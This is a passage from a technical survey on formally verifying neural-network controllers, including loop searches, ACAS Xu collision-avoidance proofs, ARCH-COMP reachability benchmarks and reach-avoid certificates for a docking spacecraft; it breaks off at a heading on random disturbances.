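The first limit is computing time. Each piecewise-linear neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and k copies have up to 2ᵏⁿ. The robot's policy has 32 such neurons, so twelve copies have 384. Amir and colleagues had already cut the network from 64 neurons per layer to 16 to make the checks faster. Even so, 451 of the 1,560 full-turn queries went unresolved, nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit. More than half of the DDQN queries went unresolved. For Aurora, checking that the controller eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k up to 6 and hours for 7 and 8. For larger k, the solver ran for 24 hours without finding an answer.

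A controller can also stall without ever repeating a state. Suppose the cart has a working motor but its policy aims for 0.1 instead of 0, so each step halves the distance to 0.1. From x = 1 it moves to 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 and so on. It never gets below 0.1 and never visits the same position twice, so a search from x = 1 finds no loop for any k. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such stalls.

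Setting a deadline avoids the problem because the query no longer has to require that a state repeats. Eliyahu and colleagues had to use a deadline for Pensieve, a learned program that picks the resolution for each four-second piece of an online video. Its inputs include the number of pieces left, which falls at every step, so no state can recur. They asked whether Pensieve might stream a whole short video at the lowest resolution even though every piece arrived quickly. The solver found such a case for each k from 2 to 8, and the longest video was 36 seconds. It found no case in which Pensieve kept choosing higher resolutions on a very slow connection.

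Counterexamples may depend on inputs that never occur, because the model of the plant has to allow everything the real plant can do and usually allows more. The model for Aurora accepts almost any new measurement at each step, whether or not a real network could produce that sequence. The loop on an excellent network is fairly believable, since it needs only steady conditions. The violation under heavy loss needs a particular pattern of high and fluctuating loss, and someone would have to check whether real links produce it. Even when a counterexample is possible, the solver does not show how often it would arise.

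### Later work

The definition of "excellent" conditions for Aurora was a guess, and Eliyahu and colleagues call such constants "fairly ad hoc". *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduced a tool, Reinfier, that searches for the strictest value at which a property still holds. This resembles the search for the robot's shortest forward distance, but it works for any number in a specification.

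Yang and colleagues also moved verification into training. Their second tool, Reintrainer, trains a policy for a while, measures how far it is from meeting each property, and adjusts the reward accordingly. On six standard control tasks, the final policies met every property. In two of the tasks, the property was that the system always reaches its target. Ordinary training without verification also produced policies that met this property in both tasks, so Reintrainer improved safety but not progress. Reinfier's multi-step checks are still slow and still need a known plant without randomness.

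More recent proposals do not look for loops. Certificates avoid copying the network for every step of a run because their conditions concern one step at a time. If its computed sets are correct, the forward and backward method of Akinwande and colleagues cannot certify a controller that stalls, whether or not the stall repeats a state.

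## Bounding an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Marabou, the solver that whiRL uses, descends from an earlier solver called Reluplex. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested it on neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. These networks have since become one of the most popular test cases for verification tools. Most of that work checks what the networks advise at a single moment. But an aircraft follows their advice for minutes at a time, and these checks don't show whether it will avoid a collision over that period.

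### Five advisories and two aims

Engineers call the aircraft that carries ACAS Xu the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. It has seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
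- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the system's purpose as avoiding collisions while minimizing disruptive alerts. These aims conflict, because a system that turned away from every distant aircraft would have few collisions but would keep pulling the flight off course. ACAS Xu has no input for the ownship's destination, so it can help the flight make progress only by leaving its course unchanged when there is no danger.

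The designers computed the advice with dynamic programming, which scores each action by working backward from its later consequences. This produced a table of scores for the five advisories in 120 million states. The table exceeds 2 GB, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. The scores would have to fit in less than about 120 MB to run on older avionics computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

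Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. A network trained only to minimize average error gave accurate scores but often ranked a different advisory first, because the top two scores in a state tend to be close. When the table's best advisory was a turn, this network chose the same turn only 72 to 74% of the time. Penalizing errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised that to between 90 and 94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one.

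A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

The developers of ACAS Xu, unlike those discussed so far, had a list of desired outputs, but it covers only the points of a grid. The networks must also produce outputs for every state in between.

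### Checking every input in a region

A typical rule for these networks has the form "for all inputs in this region, the output satisfies this condition". The region is a range for each input, such as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. As in the steel audit, the solver looks for an input that breaks the rule, and the rule holds if there is none.

The network is hard to verify because its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged (on) and replace negative numbers with zero (off). If each unit were fixed as on or off, the network would be a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, could check it quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one.

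A small network illustrates how a solver can avoid most of them. Suppose its output is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and the rule is that y must be at most 1 whenever x is between 0 and 2.

1. The solver looks for an x between 0 and 2 with y greater than 1.
2. The unit ReLU(x) never receives a negative number in this region, so it is always on and equals x.
3. The unit ReLU(x − 1) receives numbers between −1 and 1, so the solver has to consider both cases.
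4. If that unit is off, x is at most 1, and y = x is at most 1 too. If it is on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Neither case breaks the rule, so the rule holds.

Reluplex delays the splitting in the third step. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, allows their values to be inconsistent at first, and repairs them as the search goes on. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the tightened bounds to determine which case applied to each of the others.

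Reluplex is sound in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Ten rules

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The lowest score marks the best advisory.

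| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away at a lower speed: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
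| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

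Rules 3, 4, 5 and 9 are about avoiding collisions. The other six are about not disturbing the flight, and all the violations and missing answers were for these six. Checking rule 1 took about 110 hours of computing on the networks where it held.

The networks violated rule 2 because they tend to repeat their previous advisory. After a turn, they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, which means rule 2 was too strict. The counterexample to rule 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

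Some of the proofs are of limited use because they cover situations where advice may come too late to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. Rule 3 covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees per second can no longer keep them 500 feet apart. Rule 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet with no vertical separation left, so the near mid-air collision has already happened. The required advice is sensible in both cases, but the proofs don't show whether the network turns the aircraft early enough to avoid these situations.

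### Working backward from a collision

Answering that question requires a model of how the aircraft move. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) assumes favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

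They simplified the network by rounding the state of the two aircraft to a grid before each decision. The rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, so the analysis only has to run the network and never has to reason about its neurons. The search then goes backward in time:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them.
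2. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where the advice leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that are left. Stop when there are none, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

If no states are left for any of the sets, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a starting state, Bak and Tran replay the flight with the original networks and no rounding. If that flight ends without a collision, they refine the grid and try again. Repeating this must eventually produce either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

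It produced collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, the intruder is much faster than the ownship. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. A longer range might fix this. In another, the intruder comes up from behind while the ownship is already moving away from its path, and the system turns the ownship back into it. A third flight lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that the root cause is this jump, which changes the network's input even though the intruder's direction has hardly changed.

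The rounded system was proved safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, but it does not apply to the original system. When ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second were examined, a collision was found in the original system at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that collision. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were running out of vertical separation, and about seven ended in a collision. In those collisions, the ownship flew no faster than 343 feet per second. Another 150 million encounters at equal altitude produced about 1,700 collisions, or roughly one in 88,000. A system can therefore have a very good record in simulation and still steer an aircraft into the path of another. Designers often judge collision avoidance by comparing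 the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure even if it causes a few collisions that would not have happened without it.

These flights show why verifying individual answers is not enough to verify a whole flight. The ten rules cover only parts of the state space, and each concerns a single decision. A turn that is reasonable now may lead to a state where every advisory is too late. Breaking a rule also does not always lead to a bad flight, as with rule 2.

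The closed-loop analysis covers collisions but not needless alerts. An aircraft that receives "strong right" every second flies a full circle every two minutes, so it might avoid every intruder but would never reach its destination. Rules 6 and 10 forbid such advice when the intruder is far away and not ahead, but Katz and colleagues checked each rule on only one network. None of these studies proved that the ownship can return to its course after an encounter.

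### How an estimate outgrows the truth

The backward search was exact because rounding replaced the network with a finite list of outputs, and because an aircraft turning at a fixed rate follows linear equations that are easy to run in reverse. Most closed loops have neither property, so verification tools estimate the reachable set instead.

A forward analysis works step by step from the initial states. Each step starts from the previous step's estimate, so any excess carries over and can grow.

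The cart with a working motor shows how quickly this can happen. It reaches the goal within five steps from any position between −1 and 1. Suppose that, at each step, a crude tool first calculates the range of the command −0.5x, then adds it to the range of positions. In the first step, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool concludes that the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because the tool ignores how the command depends on the position. A cart at 1 would need the command 0.5 to reach 1.5, but the policy gives that command only at −1. After five steps, the tool's estimate runs from about −7.6 to 7.6, although every real cart has reached the goal.

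One remedy is to cut the starting set into small pieces and analyze each separately. With 500 pieces of width 0.004, even the crude tool can prove that the cart arrives in five steps. But a plant with four state variables, each divided into 500 intervals, would need 500⁴ pieces, or 62.5 billion.

Another remedy is to keep the connection between position and command. If the tool first combines them into x − 0.5x = 0.5x, its estimate is exact. Doing this over several steps of a neural controller means putting copies of the network into one large problem, as in the loop searches, and the computation grows in the same way. Practical tools keep only some of the connections and split the starting set where necessary.

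A backward analysis starts from the goal. The cart can reach the goal in one step from anywhere within 0.1 of the middle, in two steps from within 0.2, and in five from within 1.6, a range wider than the whole track. With the faulty motor, the backward set never grows beyond the goal, because the cart cannot enter the goal from outside.

When the target is a collision, the estimated backward set must include every state that might lead there, so it can err only by being too large. An estimate for the goal can err only by being too small, because every state in it must be certain to arrive. If disturbances such as wind affect the plant, the states that might reach a target differ from those certain to reach it, even without estimation errors, because some states lead to the target only in some winds.

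### The ARCH-COMP competitions

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" for verification tools. Its category for neural-network controllers shows what current tools can prove about closed loops. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The first four were entered again in 2026 on the same 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, found that the tools' results had hardly changed, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several problems.

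In 2026, tools settled ten of the 12 benchmarks, either by proving the requirement or by finding a violation. The benchmarks with violations include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, and a simple airplane model that leaves its permitted range. The two unsettled benchmarks are a cart that balances a pole and a docking spacecraft that is required to obey a speed limit rather than to arrive.

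Several benchmarks do require the plant to get somewhere:

| Task | State variables | Requirement | Tools that proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight (two controllers) | 4 | Reach a target region within 5 s | All four |
| Simple car model | 4 | Reach a target region within 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | All four |
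| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | Same | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Climb to a narrow band of altitudes within 5 s and stay there | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Settle within 8 s | CORA, from a smaller starting region |

A tool may fail to prove that a controller reaches its goal even when the controller does, as happened with the quadrotor. In JuliaReach's simulations the quadrotor climbs to the right altitude, but the tool's estimate is too coarse to prove that it always will. JuliaReach succeeds only after narrowing the range of each of the six uncertain starting values by a factor of 100. But CORA proved the original requirement in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach also proved it, after cutting the starting region into 1,024 pieces and computing for almost an hour.

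For the cart-pole system, CORA had to reduce each starting range to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original region. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run involves 500 decisions, and each can loosen the computed bounds further.

How a controller is trained affects how hard it is to verify. One of the two navigation controllers was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and the other was trained in the ordinary way. CORA verified the first in about 2 seconds and the second in 412, and JuliaReach could verify only the first. A developer who plans for a proof from the start may therefore get one much faster.

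Small differences in the model can also change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum swings into the required range in time. Another tool, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously and found a violation. Both results can be right because they describe different closed loops.

The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The teams also tune their tools to each benchmark, so an engineer with a new controller should not expect the same results at the first attempt.

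### Meeting in the middle

Excess builds up with every step, so combining forward and backward analysis should help by shortening the forward part. For the cart, the forward analysis shows that every position after three steps is within 0.125 of the middle. The backward analysis shows that the cart reaches the goal in two more steps from anywhere within 0.2 of the middle. The first set fits inside the second, so the cart reaches the goal by the fifth step.

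Akinwande, Katz and colleagues published the first measurements of their version of the method in March 2026, in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. The hard part is finding a backward set from which the system is certain to reach the target. Their best procedure starts with a box that is too large, samples points in it, and tests which ones lead into the target. It then fits a smaller box among the successful points. Points between the samples could still fail, so a forward analysis has to confirm that the whole box leads into the target. If it can't, the procedure repeats from the smaller box.

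They tested three systems from the competition, each with three sizes of network. For the largest networks, the computing times in seconds were:

| System | State variables | Forward only, both properties | Combined, reaching the goal | Combined, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Simple car model | 4 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

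The combined method needs a separate run for each property, while one forward run covers both. The combined method is still much faster on the car model, taking 793 seconds in total against 2,928 for the forward analysis. For attitude control it takes about twice as long as the forward analysis, mostly because proving arrival takes so long. Akinwande and colleagues ran most of the steps forward in every case, including 47 of the 50 for the car model, and they leave the best split to future work. The results show that the method can save time on some problems, but not that it can handle many more state variables than the competition's tools.

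Developers can also use certificates, or have a simpler backup controller take over when the learned one goes wrong. A backup reduces what a proof about the network has to cover.

### What aviation authorities ask

Certification authorities accept DO-178C as a standard for airborne software. Under it, as under NASA's rules, developers trace requirements to the code and tests, and back again, to show that the software meets every requirement and that all of its code is there for a reason.

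A neural network fits this scheme poorly, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Developers can still trace requirements for the network as a whole. Each of the ten ACAS Xu rules could be a written requirement, with a solver run as its evidence. Katz and colleagues wanted such proofs because earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faulty behavior between the tested inputs. Bak and Tran suggest that their rounded system could also appeal to certifiers, since it behaves like a table and a program can check it entry by entry. Rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

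Regulators and standards bodies are still developing guidance specific to machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. SAE and EUROCAE are jointly responsible for a process standard on machine learning in aviation (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). EASA's first rule proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, so a developer who trains a controller by trial and error has little specific guidance in Europe.

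The ACAS Xu networks would be harder to classify. They learned by copying the scores in a table, which is supervised learning, but the table came from optimizing long sequences of actions, which is also the aim of reinforcement learning. An applicant could trace the networks to the table and show how closely they agree, but that would not establish whether the table's advice is safe. Bak and Tran analyzed only the networks, so the collisions they found could come from compressing the table into networks, from the table itself, or from both.

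## Proving that a docking spacecraft reaches its target

A docking spacecraft has to reach another craft while staying below a speed limit. Mandal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural controllers of seven sizes for this task. They simulated each controller 4,000 times for at most 2,000 steps, with the spacecraft starting at rest up to 10 m from the target along each axis.

| Hidden layers | Safe runs | Runs that docked | Average steps |
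|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 neurons | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 2 of 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 2 of 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 2 of 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 2 of 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 4 of 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 2 of 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The smallest network was safe in every run but docked in only 10% of them, so a developer who measured only safety would have picked a controller that usually fails to dock. The next size up docked in every run but was safe in only 11%. Larger networks generally did better, but not every increase in size improved the results.

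The craft has a mass of 12 kg and moves in a plane, with the target at the origin. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocity components. The controller sets a thrust between −1 and 1 newton along each axis. The speed limit, in metres per second, is

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance to the target in metres.

The speed limit is about 0.22 m/s at 10 m from the target and 0.2 m/s at the target. Full thrust along one axis accelerates the craft from rest to 0.2 m/s in 2.4 seconds, so a controller that keeps thrusting toward the target soon exceeds the limit.

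### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Searching for failures with one copy of the network per time step is impractical here because even the fastest controllers need about 50 steps on average. Certificates don't need these copies because their conditions concern only one step at a time.

The oldest certificates are Lyapunov functions, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published his theory of stability in 1892. They generalize the idea of energy. A swinging pendulum loses energy to friction, and its energy cannot fall below its value at rest, so we know without computing its path that it must eventually settle. A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves.

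A barrier function is a certificate of safety. In one common form, its value is below a threshold at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state, and no step can take the system across the threshold.

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, write that engineers often built Lyapunov functions by hand, using intuition and the physics of the system. Later methods used numerical optimization to find the coefficients of a polynomial, but they are sensitive to numerical errors and generally unsound. A newer approach trains a neural network as the certificate and checks it with a solver. Mandal and colleagues do this with a certificate that covers both arrival and safety.

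### Three conditions and a proof

A reach-avoid certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. It must satisfy three conditions, for some numbers α, β and ε with α greater than β and ε greater than zero:

- **Start:** V is at most β on every starting state.
- **Unsafe:** V is at least α on every unsafe state.
- **Fall:** from any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

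V must also have a lower bound, L. The proof that every run then arrives safely takes four steps:

1. The run starts with V at most β.
2. While the run is outside the goal, each step lowers V by at least ε. V therefore stays at or below β, and the fall condition applies again at the next step.
3. Every unsafe state has a V of at least α, which is more than β, so the run cannot enter one.
4. After t steps without arrival, V is at most β − tε. Since V cannot be below L, t cannot exceed (β − L)/ε, and the run must reach the goal by then.

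This argument covers the run only until the craft arrives. The fall condition does not apply to goal states, so the proof does not rule out the craft leaving the docking region again and breaking the speed limit. The guarantee is enough if a latch or another controller takes over at docking.

### Where distance fails as a certificate

For the cart, the certificate V can be the distance from the middle, |x|, on the track and 2 everywhere off it. If V were |x| off the track too, positions just off it would have a V barely above 1, so no α would separate them from β = 1.

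With a working motor, V meets all three conditions with ε = 0.025 and L = 0, which gives a deadline of 40 steps. With the faulty motor, the fall condition fails, for example at x = 0.125, where the cart gets stuck.

No other function would work, because V cannot fall if the state does not change. A loop through several states also rules out a certificate, since V would have to fall at every step and still return to its original value. Requiring V to fall by at least a fixed ε at each step also rules out stalls in which the state never repeats, which a search for loops misses. When the cart's policy aims for 0.1 instead of 0, V falls at every step from x = 1, but the decreases shrink toward zero, so no fixed ε works.

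Distance to the target can fail as a certificate for the spacecraft even when the controller always docks. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, that the craft may move away from the target before it approaches. If it is drifting away at 0.2 m/s, it needs 2.4 seconds of full thrust along one axis to stop and travels another 0.24 m while doing so. A suitable V must depend on both position and velocity, which makes it hard to write by hand.

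### Training and checking in a loop

The controllers that Mandal and colleagues verified have two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificates have two of 30. They looked for the smallest networks for which the following procedure would finish in a reasonable time:

1. Train the controller alone by reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and certificate together on a sample of states until none of these states breaks a condition.
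3. Use the solver Marabou to search the whole region for a state that does.
4. If Marabou finds one, add several states near it to the sample and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

The added states surround the counterexample because a network trained on a single point might correct its behavior only there.

Step 2 minimizes a penalty instead of using a reward. One part of the penalty measures how far V exceeds β on the starting states, and the other measures how far V's fall at each step is short of the required amount. The second part has ten times the weight because the fall condition is harder to satisfy. Training also uses a wider margin than the proof needs. The required fall is 0.0001 per step at the sampled states during training, but only 0.0000001 in the solver's check.

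To check the fall condition in step 3, the solver needs one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for the state before the step and one for the state after it. Together they have 160 hidden neurons, while chaining 50 copies of the controller would require 2,000.

The solver also needs every condition in piecewise-linear form. The proofs therefore use a square docking region 0.7 m wide, which fits inside the benchmark's circular region, 1 m in diameter. The speed limit contains square roots, so the researchers replaced it with a slightly stricter piecewise-linear limit, which ensures that the original limit is also met. In the companion paper, they used 400 directions to approximate each distance or speed, which keeps the error below about 0.004%.

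Some of the changes made the task itself easier. The original benchmark used 256 neurons per layer and started the craft up to 150 m from the target. For the initial training, Mandal and colleagues reduced the starting distance to 5 m. They also removed two of the controller's inputs, the craft's speed and the current speed limit.

The loop adjusts both the controller and the certificate, so the proof applies only to the final version of the controller. A developer who cannot change an existing controller would have to find a certificate for it, and might not succeed.

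### Filtering

It is hard to make a neural network satisfy all three conditions over a whole region. Mandal and colleagues made this easier with a technique they call filtering. A short piece of ordinary code returns −10 if a state is in the goal and 1.2 if it is unsafe, and calls the network only for the remaining states.

With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, the unsafe condition then holds automatically. The fixed goal value helps with the fall condition, because an untrained network might give some goal states a high V, and entering the goal could then raise V instead of lowering it. For a filtered certificate, the solver only has to show that each step from a relevant state avoids unsafe states and either enters the goal or lowers V by at least ε.

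The researchers compared certificates with and without filtering on five square starting regions. The notation [-3,3] means that both position coordinates are between −3 and 3 m. The craft always starts at rest, and it is unsafe if it goes more than 1 m outside the square along either axis or breaks the speed limit. Each method had five attempts per region, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt.

Without filtering, only one of the 25 attempts succeeded, on the smallest region. With filtering, 12 succeeded: all five on [-1,1], all five on [-2,2] and two on [-3,3]. No attempt succeeded on [-4,4] or [-5,5] with either method.

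### Chaining certificates

To cover larger regions, Mandal and colleagues divided the journey among several controllers, each with its own certificate. Suppose one controller can dock from anywhere in [-3,3]. A second controller, for [-5,5], only has to bring the craft to a state where the first certificate is at most β, and the first controller can take over from there. A third controller can then bring the craft from [-7,7] to a state that the second certificate covers, and so on.

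The handover depends on the certificate's value as well as the craft's position. A craft coming from farther out is still moving when it enters [-3,3], but the first controller's starting states all have the craft at rest. The fall condition covers every state where V is at most β, including states where the craft is moving, so the proof still holds after the handover.

| Starting region | Single certificate, no filter | Single certificate, filter | Chain | Fastest time for the chain |
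|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-3,3] | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 stages, 5 of 5 | 2.4 hours |
| [-4,4] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 stages, 5 of 5 | 1.6 hours |
| [-5,5] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 stages, 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| [-11,11] | not tried | not tried | 5 stages, 5 of 5 | 5.7 hours |

The success counts for the chains are for the last stage. The five-stage chain covers a starting area more than 13 times that of the largest single certificate. Its time of 5.7 hours is the sum of the fastest times for each stage, and using the average time for the last stage raises the total to 7.7 hours. The chain also starts from a certificate for [-3,3], which three of the five attempts failed to produce within 12 hours.

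Each new stage needs only the previous certificate and the original goal, so the solver's task does not grow with the length of the chain. However, someone has to choose the intermediate regions, and there is no general method for this yet. Going from [-11,11] to the benchmark's original 150 m would take about 70 more stages at the same spacing, if the method still worked at that distance.

### A weaker proof for a larger region

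In the companion paper, Mandal and colleagues also tried k-induction, which checks k consecutive steps from any state in a region. They used it to prove that, within some number of steps, either the distance to the target or the craft's speed falls by more than a fixed amount. They measured distance as |x| + |y| and speed in the same way, to keep both piecewise-linear.

This worked for positions up to 25 m from the target along each axis and velocity components up to 0.2 m/s. The researchers divided the region into 71 parts and verified all of them, with values of k from 1 to 12. The parts near the target were the hardest to verify.

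The result implies that the craft must at some point move toward the target. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by at least a fixed amount, and it cannot go below zero. But the result does not prove that the craft docks. For example, a craft that alternated between being 10 m away at 0.1 m/s and 11 m away at 0.05 m/s would satisfy the property forever without arriving, because going from the first state to the second lowers the speed and going back lowers the distance. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to prove that a craft moving toward the target keeps getting closer, which they left for future work.

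The first attempts at k-induction used the benchmark's original, larger controller and failed in many parts of the region. In one counterexample, the craft started almost at rest about 0.7 m from the target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps. Changing the reward to favor direct approaches made the trajectories much easier to verify.

Other methods failed even with the redesigned controller. One of them divided the state space into cells and recorded which cells the craft could reach from each cell. If the graph had no cycles and no path left the region, the craft would have to dock. But the graph still had cycles, even with smaller cells. A cycle in the graph does not prove that the craft can follow it, because the points where the craft enters a cell may not be the ones that lead to the next cell.

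### How long the proof allows

The proof gives a deadline of (β − L)/ε steps. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷ but did not report L. For illustration, suppose that L is −10. The deadline is then

(1 − (−10)) / 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁸ steps.

In simulation, most of the networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The guaranteed time is about two million times as long, which would be about three and a half years if a step lasted one second. When stages are chained, their deadlines add up.

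L is a lower bound on the network's output outside the goal and has to be computed. It is not the −10 that filtering assigns to goal states. The companion paper describes how to compute it by using Marabou to search for a state with V below some value, lowering the value to the V of that state, and repeating until no such state exists. It also notes that a lower bound must exist because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. The existence of a bound is enough to prove eventual arrival, but using the lowest number a computer can represent as L would give an absurdly long deadline.

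A larger ε would shorten the deadline. With L = −10, a deadline of 1,000 steps requires ε = 0.011, which is 110,000 times the value used. The actual falls are probably larger than 10⁻⁷, since the training target was 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states. But even a fall of 10⁻⁴ at every step would give a deadline of 110,000 steps.

Certificates with tighter deadlines exist in principle. If a controller always arrives safely within N steps, let V be the number of steps remaining, or N + 1 for any state from which the controller does not arrive safely within N steps. This V satisfies all three conditions with β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1, and it gives a deadline of exactly N steps. For the cart with a working motor, V starts at 5 and counts down to 0. But such a function jumps from one whole number to the next, often along complicated boundaries, and a small network may not reproduce it. The certificates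 in this study are easier to learn and verify, but they guarantee much less about timing.

The proof therefore rules out a permanent stall, but not a delay long enough to use up the spacecraft's limited fuel and end the mission. An operator would still need evidence about docking times, such as the simulations, or a proof that the spacecraft docks by a specific deadline.

### Errors in the model and the arithmetic

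The fall condition involves the next state, so the proof depends on the model that predicts it. The model is a standard linear approximation of how two nearby craft in orbit move relative to each other. Within 10 m of the target, orbital effects are small. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 0.2 m/s, they change the craft's acceleration by less than 0.0005 m/s², compared with 0.083 m/s² from full thrust. A thruster 1% too strong would add 0.0008 m/s², so errors in thrust are likely to matter more than errors from simplifying the orbit. The model also assumes that the controller knows the craft's exact position and velocity, and that the craft's mass stays constant as it burns fuel.

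If the proof guarantees only that V falls by 10⁻⁷, even a tiny error of this kind in the next state could make V rise instead. A developer can allow for such errors by requiring V to fall for every next state within some distance of the predicted one. This makes the proof more robust, but the condition is harder to satisfy.

The arithmetic raises a similar problem. Near 1, single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, the same size as ε. Optimizers like those Marabou can call usually accept small constraint violations, often around 10⁻⁶. The docking proofs could still be correct, but a larger ε or an independent check in exact arithmetic would make them more convincing.

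In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) handle such cases with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A language model proposes a certificate as a formula, and solvers check its conditions. Some solvers can return an answer that holds only for a slightly relaxed version of a condition, which Cao and colleagues treat as inconclusive. For these conditions, and those on which the solvers run out of time, the language model writes a proof, which Lean accepts only if it is valid.

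In one example, the solvers proved three of the four conditions, but the fourth, which contains a cosine, exceeded the 30-second time limit. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof. The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, including 22 certificates that solvers alone could not fully verify. The problems cover stability and safety but not reach-avoid tasks such as docking, and the certificates are formulas instead of neural networks.

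### Random disturbances

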